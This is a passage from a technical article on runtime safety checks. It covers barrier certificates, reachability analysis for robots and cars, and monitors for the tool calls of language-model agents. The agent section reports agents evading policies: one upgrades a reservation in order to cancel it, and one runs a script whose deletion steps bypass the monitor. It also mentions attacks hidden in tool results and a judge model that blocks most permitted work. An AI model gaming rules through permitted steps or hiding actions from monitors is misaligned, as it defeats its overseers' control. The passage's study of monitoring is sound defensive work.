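In the starting region, x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.4625, and in the unsafe region it is at least 0.5625. Any c between these values separates the two regions, and the published certificate uses 0.5. Each step makes the sum of squares 10,000 times smaller, so h never increases. An SMT solver then verifies the certificate by proving that no state breaks any of the conditions.

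If the system's controller is fixed, nothing remains to be checked at run time, because the certificate covers everything the system can do. A gate for an untrusted agent needs a function that some available action can always keep at or below zero. The gate predicts the next state, evaluates h there, and blocks the action if the result is positive. In the example this would take two multiplications, an addition and a comparison. (Some controllers instead solve a small optimization problem in every cycle to find the closest action that satisfies a barrier condition.)

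The search gets harder as the system grows. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 495 in eight. Standard optimization methods become slow at this size, and someone still has to choose the template. Taheri and colleagues gave that choice to a language model. Their program looks up a similar solved problem and asks the model for a certificate. It tests the proposal on 5,000 sample points and passes it to an SMT solver only if no sample breaks a condition. If the certificate fails, the program tells the model why and asks for another, allowing up to 25 proposals per problem.

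They tested the program on 100 systems with one to eight variables. In 68 of these, the model also had to design a controller, which could serve as a gate's fallback. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90, compared with 41 when it got a single prompt and no help. ChatGPT-4o solved 46, compared with 17. Much of the improvement came from repeated attempts. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given a similar problem as an example, it solved 49 on its first try, only eight more than without the example. Much stronger models are available now, so these rates probably understate what language models can do.

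The ten problems that Claude Sonnet 4 failed to solve had complicated dynamics, such as combined trigonometric and exponential terms. For some, the model found no valid function. For others, the SMT solvers often timed out or could not decide whether the conditions held. Taheri and colleagues report no solver times in seconds. A better language model may propose functions that are easier to check, but it doesn't make the solver faster. The program also sometimes replaces difficult terms with Taylor approximations, and a proof about an approximation covers the original system only if it accounts for the error.

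### What still takes an expert

Proofs in dL require less manual work than the number of steps suggests, but the remaining work is specialized. KeYmaera X proved 27 of the 32 statements from the four adaptive case studies automatically or with trivial hints, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. That estimate doesn't include the time to write the model and find an invariant. If the model contains no unknown functions and its differential equations have polynomial solutions, an algorithm can in principle decide all the statements. Otherwise, the prover may need help.

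The safety requirement needs as much care as the model. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "no collisions" for a robot among moving obstacles. Passive safety requires the robot to be standing still during any collision, so a robot can satisfy it by stopping right in front of a vehicle that can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety is stricter and also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. Both can be proved, and the gate enforces whichever one the engineers chose.

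Although new values don't require a new proof, a new kind of system does. The train's proof is valid only for a fixed limit e. If the train has to keep a safe distance from another train that may brake or back up, the invariant must include the other train's position and speed. Changing the values of A, B and T can't adapt the old proof to this problem. Engineers have to extend the model, then find and prove another invariant, though they may be able to reuse parts of the earlier proof.

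## Reachability checks with hard deadlines in cars and robots

The proof for the train works because engineers know in advance what the train has to avoid. A car in traffic or a robot arm beside a person faces a new arrangement of moving obstacles at every moment, and nobody can prove a separate formula for each arrangement. In every control cycle, the gate can instead compute everywhere the machine and the obstacles could be in the near future and check whether the machine's possible positions overlap with those of the obstacles. The check has to finish before the next control decision, which typically follows within 10 to 100 ms, according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019).

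### Sets of possible positions

A reachable set contains every state a system can reach within a given time, from any starting state and under any disturbance the model allows. Programs can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute a simpler shape that is certain to contain it, such as a chain of boxes. If the shapes for the machine and the obstacle never overlap at the same moment, a collision is impossible in the model. If they do overlap, the action may still be safe, because the overlap may lie only in the extra space the simpler shapes added.

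Suppose a robot drives down a corridor at 0.9 to 1.1 m/s toward a person 2.5 m away, who may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. After half a second, the robot has moved at most 0.55 m, and the person is still at least 1.5 m from the robot's starting point. After about 0.8 seconds, the set of positions the robot could have reached touches the set the person could have reached. A gate that requires a full second without overlap would therefore block the robot.

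This is stricter than necessary if the robot can brake. Suppose it can stop within 0.3 seconds and the gate runs every 0.1 seconds. The gate then only has to show that the robot can carry on for 0.1 seconds and then stop safely. The robot covers at most 0.28 m in that time, while the person stays at least 1.7 m from its starting point, so the gate allows the action and checks again 0.1 seconds later.

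The Simplex design is built around this idea. An unverified complex controller normally drives the machine, but a decision module can switch between it and a simpler safety controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the module examines what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more control interval and the safety controller then took over. As a result, if the system starts in a state from which the safety controller can recover, it will always remain in such states.

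### A path-following robot in 2026

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) moves the slow part of this check offline. Its wheeled robot has to stay within 1 m of a planned path. A program divides the robot's possible offsets and headings into cells, and the path's possible curvatures into ranges. For each combination, it computes the reachable set under the safety controller. It certifies the cell if the robot never strays more than 1 m from the path and ends up in a small region from which it is sure to settle back onto the path. Certifying one safety controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 7 155H and 64 GB of memory.

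At run time, the gate predicts where the agent's action will take the robot and estimates the curvature ahead. It then looks up whether the predicted state lies in a certified cell for every curvature the robot may meet while it recovers. On the robot's own Intel Core i7-12700TE, the check took 0.028 ms on average over 81,749 cycles. The slowest check took 4.13 ms, almost 150 times the mean but less than a tenth of the 50 ms control cycle. Jäger and colleagues have not proven an upper bound on the check's run time and call for a formal timing analysis.

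In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control cycle ahead kept the robot within 1 m of the path in all 4,000 runs. The real robot needed a much longer prediction. The table gives totals for tests on circular tracks, in which the team injected faults into the complex controller.

| Prediction | Interventions | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
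| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The model behind the proof leaves out wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration. A longer prediction compensates by making the gate intervene earlier, but the team found the right length by experiment, so the proof doesn't cover the real robot. The team also used the gate, with a prediction of 0.6 seconds, to supervise a neural network trained to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path, and the gate took over three times in total, for about a second at most.

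### When the answer comes late

A robot arm that works near people has less time. In the simulations in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), a learning agent chooses a new target for the arm about five times a second, and the gate checks the motion every 4 ms. The gate encloses each link of the arm and each part of the person in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap only if the distance between their center lines is no greater than the sum of their radii, so each test needs little arithmetic.

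The person's capsules grow with time, on the assumption that none of the person's joints moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an industrial safety standard. Under the paper's braking limits, a robot joint at top speed needs about 0.23 seconds to stop, and the person's hand could move 45 cm in that time. A check took 0.5 ms on average on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10750H and 32 GB of memory, but the paper doesn't give a worst-case time.

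A late answer need not cause an accident, because the arm always has a verified way to stop. At the start of each cycle, its computer holds a stopping motion that begins at the end of that cycle. During the cycle, it plans one more step toward the agent's target, followed by a new stopping motion, and checks both. If both pass in time, the arm takes the step and the new stopping motion replaces the old one. If either fails, or if the check is still running when the cycle ends, the arm follows the stopping motion it already has. This argument holds for every cycle, provided the arm starts at rest.

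The argument holds only if the old stopping motion is still safe when the arm uses it, so the gate has to verify that motion against everywhere the person could be until the arm has stopped. This verification is valid only if the person keeps to the speed limit, the sensors stay within their error bounds, and the arm follows its planned motion. Switching to the stopping motion must not depend on the late check. Standing still also has to count as safe. The safety requirement permits the person to walk into a stationary arm, which the simulated person did in about 10 percent of the test episodes.

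With randomly chosen goals, an agent without the gate hit the person while moving in about 20 percent of episodes. The gated agent never did, and both ended up reaching about 65 percent of their goals. When the person stood on the shortest path, only the gated agent learned to go around them.

The machine also keeps moving while the computer runs the check. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard remedy. The designers reserve a fixed computing time, the program computes every state the machine could reach during that time, and the check starts from this set instead of the current state. If the computation overruns, the machine keeps to its previous safe plan or carries out a failsafe maneuver.

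*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies verified fallbacks to automated cars. The method checks each trajectory the car plans to follow and supplies a fallback for critical situations. It guarantees legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users behave in any way the traffic rules allow. If the set of positions they could reach also covered every illegal maneuver, it would soon fill the road and leave the car no safe action. Althoff reports in *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an article from the Technical University of Munich, that the method did not make the car drive any worse in simulated everyday traffic.

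### A coarse answer first

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) computes reachable sets at run time with an anytime algorithm, which produces a usable answer early and improves it while time remains. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) extends the algorithm to moving obstacles and tests it on a one-tenth-scale model racing car.

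The algorithm first covers the next second of driving with ten boxes, assuming the car holds its current steering and throttle. If time remains, it halves the time step and starts again with 20 smaller boxes, then 40, and so on. The boxes in every round enclose all the states the model allows, so one round without an overlap proves the action safe. Further rounds help only with safe actions that were rejected when the boxes were coarser.

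Each round takes about twice as long as the one before, so the program can estimate whether another will fit in its time budget. It always completes a round before using the result, so it sometimes exceeds the budget. Each row of the next table covers 30 one-minute runs at 1 m/s. The fourth column gives the time of the slowest check in each run, averaged over the 30 runs, so some checks took longer than the figure shown.

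| Computer | Budget | Mean | Slowest per run | Checks over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, Intel Core i7-8750 | 10 ms | 6.9 ms | 11.1 ms | 0.27% |
| Laptop, Intel Core i7-8750 | 25 ms | 14.9 ms | 28.4 ms | 2.83% |
| Car's Jetson TX2 | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
| Car's Jetson TX2 | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

The control cycle lasted 50 ms, so a check that ran over its budget could still finish in time for the next command. The algorithm abandons a round as soon as it finds an overlap, which happened more often on the narrow real track than on the wide simulated one, so the Jetson's low mean run times don't show that it is the faster computer.

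Musau and colleagues ran the program on ordinary Linux, which cannot guarantee when a task finishes. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* presents a version that adjusts its precision to the time left before the deadline. The smallest upper bound on its running time is 32.861 ms on an Infineon XMC4500, a small embedded processor, which would fit a 50 ms cycle but not a 10 ms one.

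A check that meets its deadline helps little if the fallback is poor. Musau and colleagues tested three controllers in simulated races with other cars, with five runs in each of 12 settings. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision.

| Controller | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
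| Steers toward the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

All ten collisions in the last row happened at 0.5 m/s, in two settings where the same controller had no collisions without the gate. The safety controller was a slower version of the gap-following controller, and nobody had verified it. It drove at no more than 0.3 m/s while the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so they may have run into it. The gate also assumed that the other cars would keep their speed and direction, which is a much weaker basis than allowing for every legal maneuver. A much longer look-ahead eliminated the collisions in later experiments, but the safety controller then drove far more of the time.

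### Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish gates by how they deal with unsafe actions:

- Action replacement substitutes another action that the gate knows to be safe, either a stored fallback or a random choice from the safe actions.
- Action projection finds the safe action closest to the agent's proposal.
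- Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, as a pre-shield does.

Replacing an unsafe action with a stored fallback needs the least computation, since the gate checks only one action and already has the alternative. It is the only feasible option when there is no time to work out which actions are safe. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, which can have a complicated shape when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues simplified this set to a box centered on the middle of the agent's range. If a car can steer between −30 and 30 degrees and everything from −10 to 25 is safe, the box covers only −10 to 10, so the agent can't use the safe angles between 10 and 25.

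They compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). No method broke the safety rules. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and penalizing the agent each time the gate intervened improved the results further. Both tasks are simple, however. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that a replacement can differ so much from the agent's proposal that the agent never completes its task.

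Their own gate uses projection. It computes one reachable set for all available actions, with the action as a variable in the formula. Suppose a robot's position after one second is 3 + 2a, give or take 0.1, where the agent chooses a between −1 and 1. With a wall at 4, a must stay below 0.45, so the gate changes a proposed 0.8 to a value just below 0.45. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the problem becomes an either-or choice, and the solving time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

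The table gives mean times for solving the optimization problem, and the paper reports no worst-case times. Kochdumper and colleagues saved time during the run by computing reachable sets offline for ranges of starting states.

| System | Look-ahead | Replanning | Mean solving time | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model racing car | 2 s | when ready | 140 ms | 1.9 GHz six-core ARMv8 |
| Simulated car in traffic | 0.8 s | every 400 ms | 43 ms | 2.9 GHz quad-core i7 |
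| Simulated 2D quadrotor | 0.5 s | every 20 ms | 4 ms | 2.9 GHz quad-core i7 |

The model car drove at no more than 0.5 m/s, so it moved up to 7 cm during an average computation. A real car at 30 m/s would cover more than 4 m in the same time. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the gate cut collisions from ten to zero and raised the share of scenarios in which the car reached its goal from 95.35 to 96.25 percent.

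### Barrier-function filters

A simpler form of projection uses a function like the barrier certificates described earlier, which are at most zero in safe states. A barrier-function filter limits how fast this function h may rise:

rate of change of h ≤ −γh

The constant γ sets how late the filter starts limiting the agent's action. Suppose the agent directly controls a robot's speed and h is the robot's position minus a wall's position. Two meters from the wall, h is −2, so with γ = 1 per second the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s. At half a meter, the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the agent proposes a higher speed, the filter reduces it to the limit.

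With several controls and several obstacles, the filter must find the closest action that meets all the limits. In many machines the rate of change of h depends linearly on the action. The search is then a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints, and the filter solves one in every control cycle. Embedded solvers usually need well under a millisecond for a quadratic program with a few variables. For comparison, the quadrotor in the table above had nonlinear constraints, but its safe actions also formed a single region without either-or choices, and solving took a measured 4 ms.

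If the machine responds to the action in a nonlinear way, the search gets harder and its worst-case time is very hard to bound. Jäger and colleagues note that motor limits or conflicting constraints can leave the program without a solution. They also note that tiny changes near the boundary of the safe region can switch the filter on and off rapidly, which makes the machine jerk and wears out its parts. Krasowski and colleagues add that a suitable h is hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

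Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives every state a score, such as the distance the machine can guarantee to keep from an obstacle under the worst disturbance. Standard methods compute the scores on a grid that grows rapidly with the number of state variables, the same problem that limits shield tables. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems With An FPGA*, built a circuit on a configurable chip that recomputed the scores for a four-dimensional car model five times a second. The circuit was up to 16 times faster than an optimized program and always took the same time.

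*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a neural network to approximate the scores, which avoids the grid. It applies this method to a racing car with seven dimensions and a quadrotor with 13. The car needed more computing time and training data than the quadrotor, so the difficulty depended more on the problem than on the number of dimensions. A filter inspired by barrier functions then uses the scores to correct a learned driver. Because the network only approximates the scores, a hard guarantee also needs a bound on the approximation error.

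### Speed in exchange for permissiveness

Larger safety margins can make a check faster. When a car passes an obstacle, many consecutive reachable sets touch it and produce almost identical constraints. Kochdumper and colleagues merged each group of similar constraints into one strict enough to cover them all. The mean solving time in traffic fell from 43 to 35 ms, and the car reached its goal in one fewer of the 2,000 scenarios.

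At the other extreme, the program in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) keeps refining its approximations of the reachable sets until it can prove or disprove safety. It took 64 seconds to prove that one planned trajectory was safe among six other vehicles. That is acceptable offline but too slow while driving, because a car at 15 m/s travels almost a kilometer in that time.

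Allowing for uncertainty in the model can limit the agent much more. Musau and colleagues widened the ranges for the physical constants in their car model and measured how much of the time the gate let the neural network drive.

| Uncertainty in the constants | Network drives, exact position known | Network drives, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
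| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

With the exact position known, the median area of the reachable set was eight times as large at 30 percent uncertainty as at zero. With an estimated position and 45 percent uncertainty, it was about 240 times as large, and the safety controller drove almost all the time. The reachable set grows even faster over a longer horizon, but a shorter one may not leave the car enough time to stop.

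## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "refund $50 to customer 1182". The program that runs the agent can log every call and hold the next one back until a check has finished. Many company rules concern only the order and contents of these calls, so a gate can check for violations using only the log, whereas a gate for a car has to predict where things will move.

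### From a sentence to a check

Take the rule "no refund before identity is verified". Someone first has to decide which calls count as refunds and which as successful verifications. In linear temporal logic, the rule then becomes

(no refund until a verification succeeds) or (never a refund)

The second half covers sessions in which nobody is ever verified and nobody gets a refund.

A program can turn this formula into an automaton with the states "not verified", "verified" and "violated". Every session starts in "not verified". A successful verification moves it to "verified", where refunds are allowed. A refund in the starting state would move it to "violated", so the gate blocks the call before it runs. The current state records all the history the gate needs, so the gate never rereads the log.

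This version of the rule allows the agent to verify one customer and refund another. To prevent this, the check has to compare the customer number in the refund with the numbers in earlier verifications. The gate must then store the numbers of verified customers, which requires more than three states.

A gate for tool calls can require time for three tasks. A person or a language model translates the written rule into logic, ideally only once. The gate then checks the resulting formula at every call. Rules too vague for a formula, such as "don't send anything the user would object to", need a judge model, which is a second language model that reads each proposed action and gives a verdict.

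### Updating a state with each call

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a gate called ContrAgent. Each of its rules is a contract made up of an assumption, which states what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorization data, and a guarantee, which states what the agent must then do. If a contract fails, ContrAgent reports whether the agent or its surroundings broke it.

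At every call, ContrAgent makes simple checks, such as whether the agent is calling a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how often the agent has used the tool. Suppose a contract requires approval before a refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the check on the amount fails. No later action could fix this violation, so the gate blocks the call.

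ContrAgent keeps the part of the formula that the session still has to satisfy and simplifies it after each call, instead of building the whole automaton in advance. Once a verification has succeeded, the refund rule simplifies to "true", leaving nothing left to check. The time per call depends on the contracts and the tests, but not on the length of the session. However, the program may report a violation late, because a formula can be impossible to satisfy before the program has simplified it to "false".

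The table shows the delay before each call on an Apple M4 Pro laptop with 24 GB of memory. The delay includes the tests and the contract updates, both run in Python.

| Benchmark | Contracts | Median (p50) | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench (customer-service procedures) | 38–65 | 0.097 ms | 0.171 ms | 0.272 ms |
| AgentDojo (attacks hidden in tool results) | 8–14 | 0.162 ms | 0.620 ms | 0.933 ms |
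| τ²-bench (customer-service conversations) | 43 | 0.592 ms | 1.067 ms | 1.380 ms |
| R-Judge (risky behavior), per record | 7 | 0.040 ms | 0.085 ms | 0.141 ms |

The number of contracts explains little of the variation in check time. SOPBench and τ²-bench used similar numbers of contracts, but the median check took six times as long on τ²-bench, so the content of the tests must matter a good deal. Xiao and colleagues don't give a maximum check time.

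They also ran the gate live on SOPBench with a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, using 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The permitted column shows how many of the permitted tasks the agent completed, and the forbidden column shows how often it correctly left a forbidden task undone.

| Method | Permitted | Forbidden | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – (1.96 s in total) |
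| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Judge model | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The judge model was as safe as ContrAgent but also blocked most of the permitted work. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

### A solver call over the whole log

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the rules in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. One skill for the data platform Databricks requires the agent to stop if the command-line tool is missing or older than version 0.292.0. In one recorded run, the version check did not return an acceptable version, but the agent continued.

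VIGIL records each call as an event with a name, arguments, a success status and a shortened output. Its policy language can require one kind of event before another, forbid an event, or require a later response. It can also require two events to involve the same object. In one driving task, an agent estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate to find moving objects, and validated only the final result. This would satisfy a rule requiring some validation before the hand-off, but it violates the rule that each intermediate result must itself be validated before use.

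For each rule, VIGIL gives the SMT solver Z3 a formula and the logged events as facts. For the refund rule, the formula would require that at least one event before each refund verified the same customer. The log fixes all the values, so Z3 doesn't have to search for numbers as it does when it corrects a robot's action. Here, it mainly identifies the condition that contradicts the log, and with it the call at fault.

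Li and colleagues timed this on 152 recorded runs, using a server with 16 logical Intel Xeon Gold 5222 CPUs and 125 GiB of memory. The mean was 4.38 seconds per run:

| Step | Mean time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the log into events | 0.063 s | 1.4% |
| Translating the policy | 4.05 s | 92.5% |
| Solving | 0.27 s | 6.2% |

A single call to Claude Opus 4.6 translates the skill's rules into VIGIL's policy language. Li and colleagues call the enforcement "effectively free" at the speed of agents, partly because a deployment can store the translated policy. But a policy can only use names that have already appeared in the run, so a stored policy may need updating when the agent first uses a new tool.

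These figures are for one pass over a complete log, but a live gate has to check each call before it runs. If VIGIL solved all the formulas again at each of 50 calls, at 0.27 seconds per call, the checks would add 13.5 seconds. The real figure would be lower because the log is shorter early in the run. Repeating the translation at each call as well would add more than three minutes.

VIGIL found 69 of the 72 runs that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 that didn't. Li and colleagues compared it with AgentSpec, an earlier rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, which found 34 and wrongly flagged 12. An AgentSpec rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test when it occurs, and the response, such as blocking the action. According to Li and colleagues, AgentSpec checks one pending action at a time and cannot connect that action to objects from much earlier. On AgentDojo, where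 a single call usually reveals the violation, the two systems scored almost the same, 298 and 290 out of 300. The comparison does not include AgentSpec's running time.

### Verifying the plan first

A gate that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart whose branches depend on the results of the calls. Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3, checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy.

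In one example, a plan for canceling a flight looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if 24 or fewer have passed. Dafny rejects it because the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If it never succeeds, the agent uses the best partly verified plan.

The agent may depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks every call. It adds the proposed call to the log and evaluates only the rules that mention the tool being called. Before a cancellation, it searches the earlier calls for a check that found no flown flights on the same reservation. VIGIL uses the Z3 solver for this kind of question, but this monitor uses a simple loop.

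He and colleagues call the monitor's overhead negligible but don't give a time per check. They compare the agent's steps with and without the monitor on airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini. The median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, and the slowest took about 9 seconds with it and 15 seconds without it. Total task time also rose more slowly with the number of steps when the monitor was on, but the paper doesn't give an overall saving in seconds. A monitor cannot make the language model faster, so either the agent took different steps or the model service responded at different speeds. He and colleagues attribute the difference to early blocking, which they say prevents mistakes that take long to repair.

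Writing and verifying the plan adds far more time than the monitor does. The next table gives the times per conversation turn on the airline tasks. The models ran on cloud services, and the table doesn't show how much of the planning time Dafny took.

| Model | Planning, median | Planning, p99 | Acting, median | Acting, p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.53 s | 7.95 s | 0.93 s | 2.12 s |
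| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 s | 4.67 s | 0.87 s | 2.24 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.83 s | 7.02 s | 0.62 s | 1.81 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.67 s | 7.84 s | 1.56 s | 2.34 s |

Soteria raised the cost of model use with GPT-5.4-mini from 3.1 to 12.5 cents per airline task. The agent completed 60 percent of tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 50 percent under AgentSpec, the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 88 and 56 percent. The advantage with GPT-5.4-mini is uncertain, because in five repeated runs with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

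The guarantee comes from the monitor. Over 50 airline tasks, an agent with an unverified plan broke 13 rules. Verifying the plan reduced this only to 10, while turning on the monitor reduced it to zero. But He and colleagues counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so the result is evidence that the monitor works, not that the formulas match the airline's policy.

### The price of a second model

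In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) train a judge model with four billion parameters to decide whether to execute each proposed action, ask the user about it, or refuse it. On one NVIDIA A40 graphics card, a review took 1.57 seconds on average over 277 steps. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step, so the review made up 30 percent of the combined time. The larger judge LlamaGuard-3-8B needed only 0.15 seconds, because it writes about 3 tokens per verdict, compared with 78 for Safety Sentry. LlamaGuard returns only "safe" or "unsafe", while Safety Sentry also gives a reason and, where appropriate, a question for the user.

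Over a long job, the difference between a formula and a judge becomes large. Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls.

500 × 0.6 ms = 0.3 seconds

500 × 1.57 s = 785 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The first line uses ContrAgent's median on τ²-bench, and the second uses Safety Sentry's mean. The agent's 500 steps would take about 31 minutes. Even if every formal check took as long as the p99 of 1.4 ms, the checks would take 0.7 seconds in total. The measurements come from different computers, but this hardly matters because they differ by a factor of about 2,600.

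The judge covers rules that the formulas can't express, but it provides no guarantee. In tests, Safety Sentry refused 93 percent of the actions it should have refused. Its overall accuracy fell from 91 to 85 percent on an email service absent from its training data.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) saves time by calling the judge only when faster checks are inconclusive. A learned classifier first checks the sequence of calls and the source of each argument. For example, a bank account number that the user typed is less suspicious than one from an incoming email. If the classifier's result is inconclusive, the program looks up sensitive values in a list of known ones, and only the remaining cases go to the judge.

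A judge call takes 1.2 seconds on average on two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 cards, but only 3.1 percent of decisions go to the judge. The other layers take less than 10 ms per run. An average run has two checked calls, so the mean delay is about 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge reviewed both. At the same rate, the judge would add about 19 seconds over 500 calls. These averages combine two very different delays, because a call waits either a few milliseconds or more than a second.

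The share of calls that need the judge also depends on the agent and the first layer. It was 15 percent for a shopping agent, and 31 percent overall when hand-defined rules replaced the learned classifier. The classifier offers no formal guarantee and relies partly on the agent's report of where each value came from. It also had trouble with unfamiliar tasks. After training on its developers' benchmark, the system let through only 64 percent of harmless runs on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, down from 96 percent. A monitor like ContrAgent could replace the classifier for the rules it can express and leave the rest to the judge.

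### Checks that look backward

Formal checks are so fast here partly because the problem is easier. In earlier sections, a model checker or reachability program computed what could happen after an action, whereas ContrAgent and Soteria's monitor check the log and the arguments of the proposed call. When ProbGuard used the model checker PRISM to look ahead, each decision took 430 ms on average, over 700 times as long as ContrAgent's median on τ²-bench.

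Checking past calls is enough to enforce the refund rule, but agents can get around other rules through a series of permitted steps. He et al. describe an agent without a gate that had to cancel two airline reservations. The policy allows cancellation of business-class tickets, so the agent upgraded one of the reservations to business class and then canceled it. The benchmark gave the agent a full score because both reservations ended up canceled. A monitor that only required a business-class ticket would also have allowed the cancellation, provided the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade. To block this trick, someone has to foresee it and write a rule against it.

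Some rules require a later action, for example that the agent read a file back after writing it. The gate can't report a violation when the agent writes the file, because the agent may still comply. ContrAgent can require the later action to come next. Otherwise it reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't take the action. Soteria can verify beforehand that every successful path through the plan includes the later action. This looks ahead, but it depends on an accurate description of what each tool does.

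The log may also leave out the step that breaks a rule. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with robots that receive commands such as "go to the hall". A monitor that forbids entering a construction area accepts this command because the command mentions only the hall. If the shortest route leads through the construction area, the robot breaks the rule. In all 12 test cases built around such hidden dangers, the monitor accepted the original plan and rejected it once GARV had listed every region along the route.

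The monitor, part of another system called RoboGuard, took an average of 0.54 ms for the original plans and 0.69 ms for the expanded ones. Das and colleagues timed each of 28 cases once, and the paper doesn't name the processor. These times exclude expanding the route, setting up the checker, all language-model calls and any search for a safer route. In a separate test on maps with 100 regions, checking every permitted route, up to four steps longer than the shortest, took a median of about 2 ms, excluding the time to build the map.

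With a map, the missing steps take little time to fill in, but software agents rarely have an equivalent. VIGIL missed a violation when an agent ran the script secure_archive.py. The policy required an integrity check before deleting the original file, but the script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original immediately. The log contained only a single command. To detect the other steps, a gate would have to monitor the script's file-system operations or analyze its code before it runs.

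### Errors the clock doesn't show

The times per call exclude the translation of the rules into logical form. That translation can be wrong, in which case a fast check enforces the wrong rule. In one of VIGIL's false alarms, a skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The language model left out the word "bulk" when translating this rule, so the gate flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

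Human review catches some of these mistakes but takes time. ContrAgent's tools translate each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the original rule, and the published delays exclude the time spent on this review. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of their three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas in total. They started from a language model's draft and went through the policies clause by clause, but still had to correct wrong formulas and add missing ones when they audited the results.

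If the work for one benchmark takes three hours, that is as long as about 6,900 reviews by Safety Sentry. An airline's service agent would reach that number quickly, so the work would save time overall and also provide a stronger guarantee. For a task that an agent does once, a judge model may be the better choice. Any change to the policy also means redoing part of the work.

Even a reviewed set of contracts can have large gaps. Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent over 5,435 recorded SOPBench sessions in which an agent had done something forbidden, and it caught 75.1 percent. When they gave it perfect information about whether the key action had succeeded, the figure rose only to 75.4 percent, because the contracts didn't cover the remaining sessions.

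A policy may also rely partly on information that a real deployment lacks. On AgentDojo, ContrAgent cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7 to 11.1 percent, at 0.16 ms per call. But it took the legitimate recipients and other targets for each task from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company would have to build that list from the user's request or its own records, and the 0.16 ms doesn't account for that work or the errors it could introduce.

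### After a blocked call

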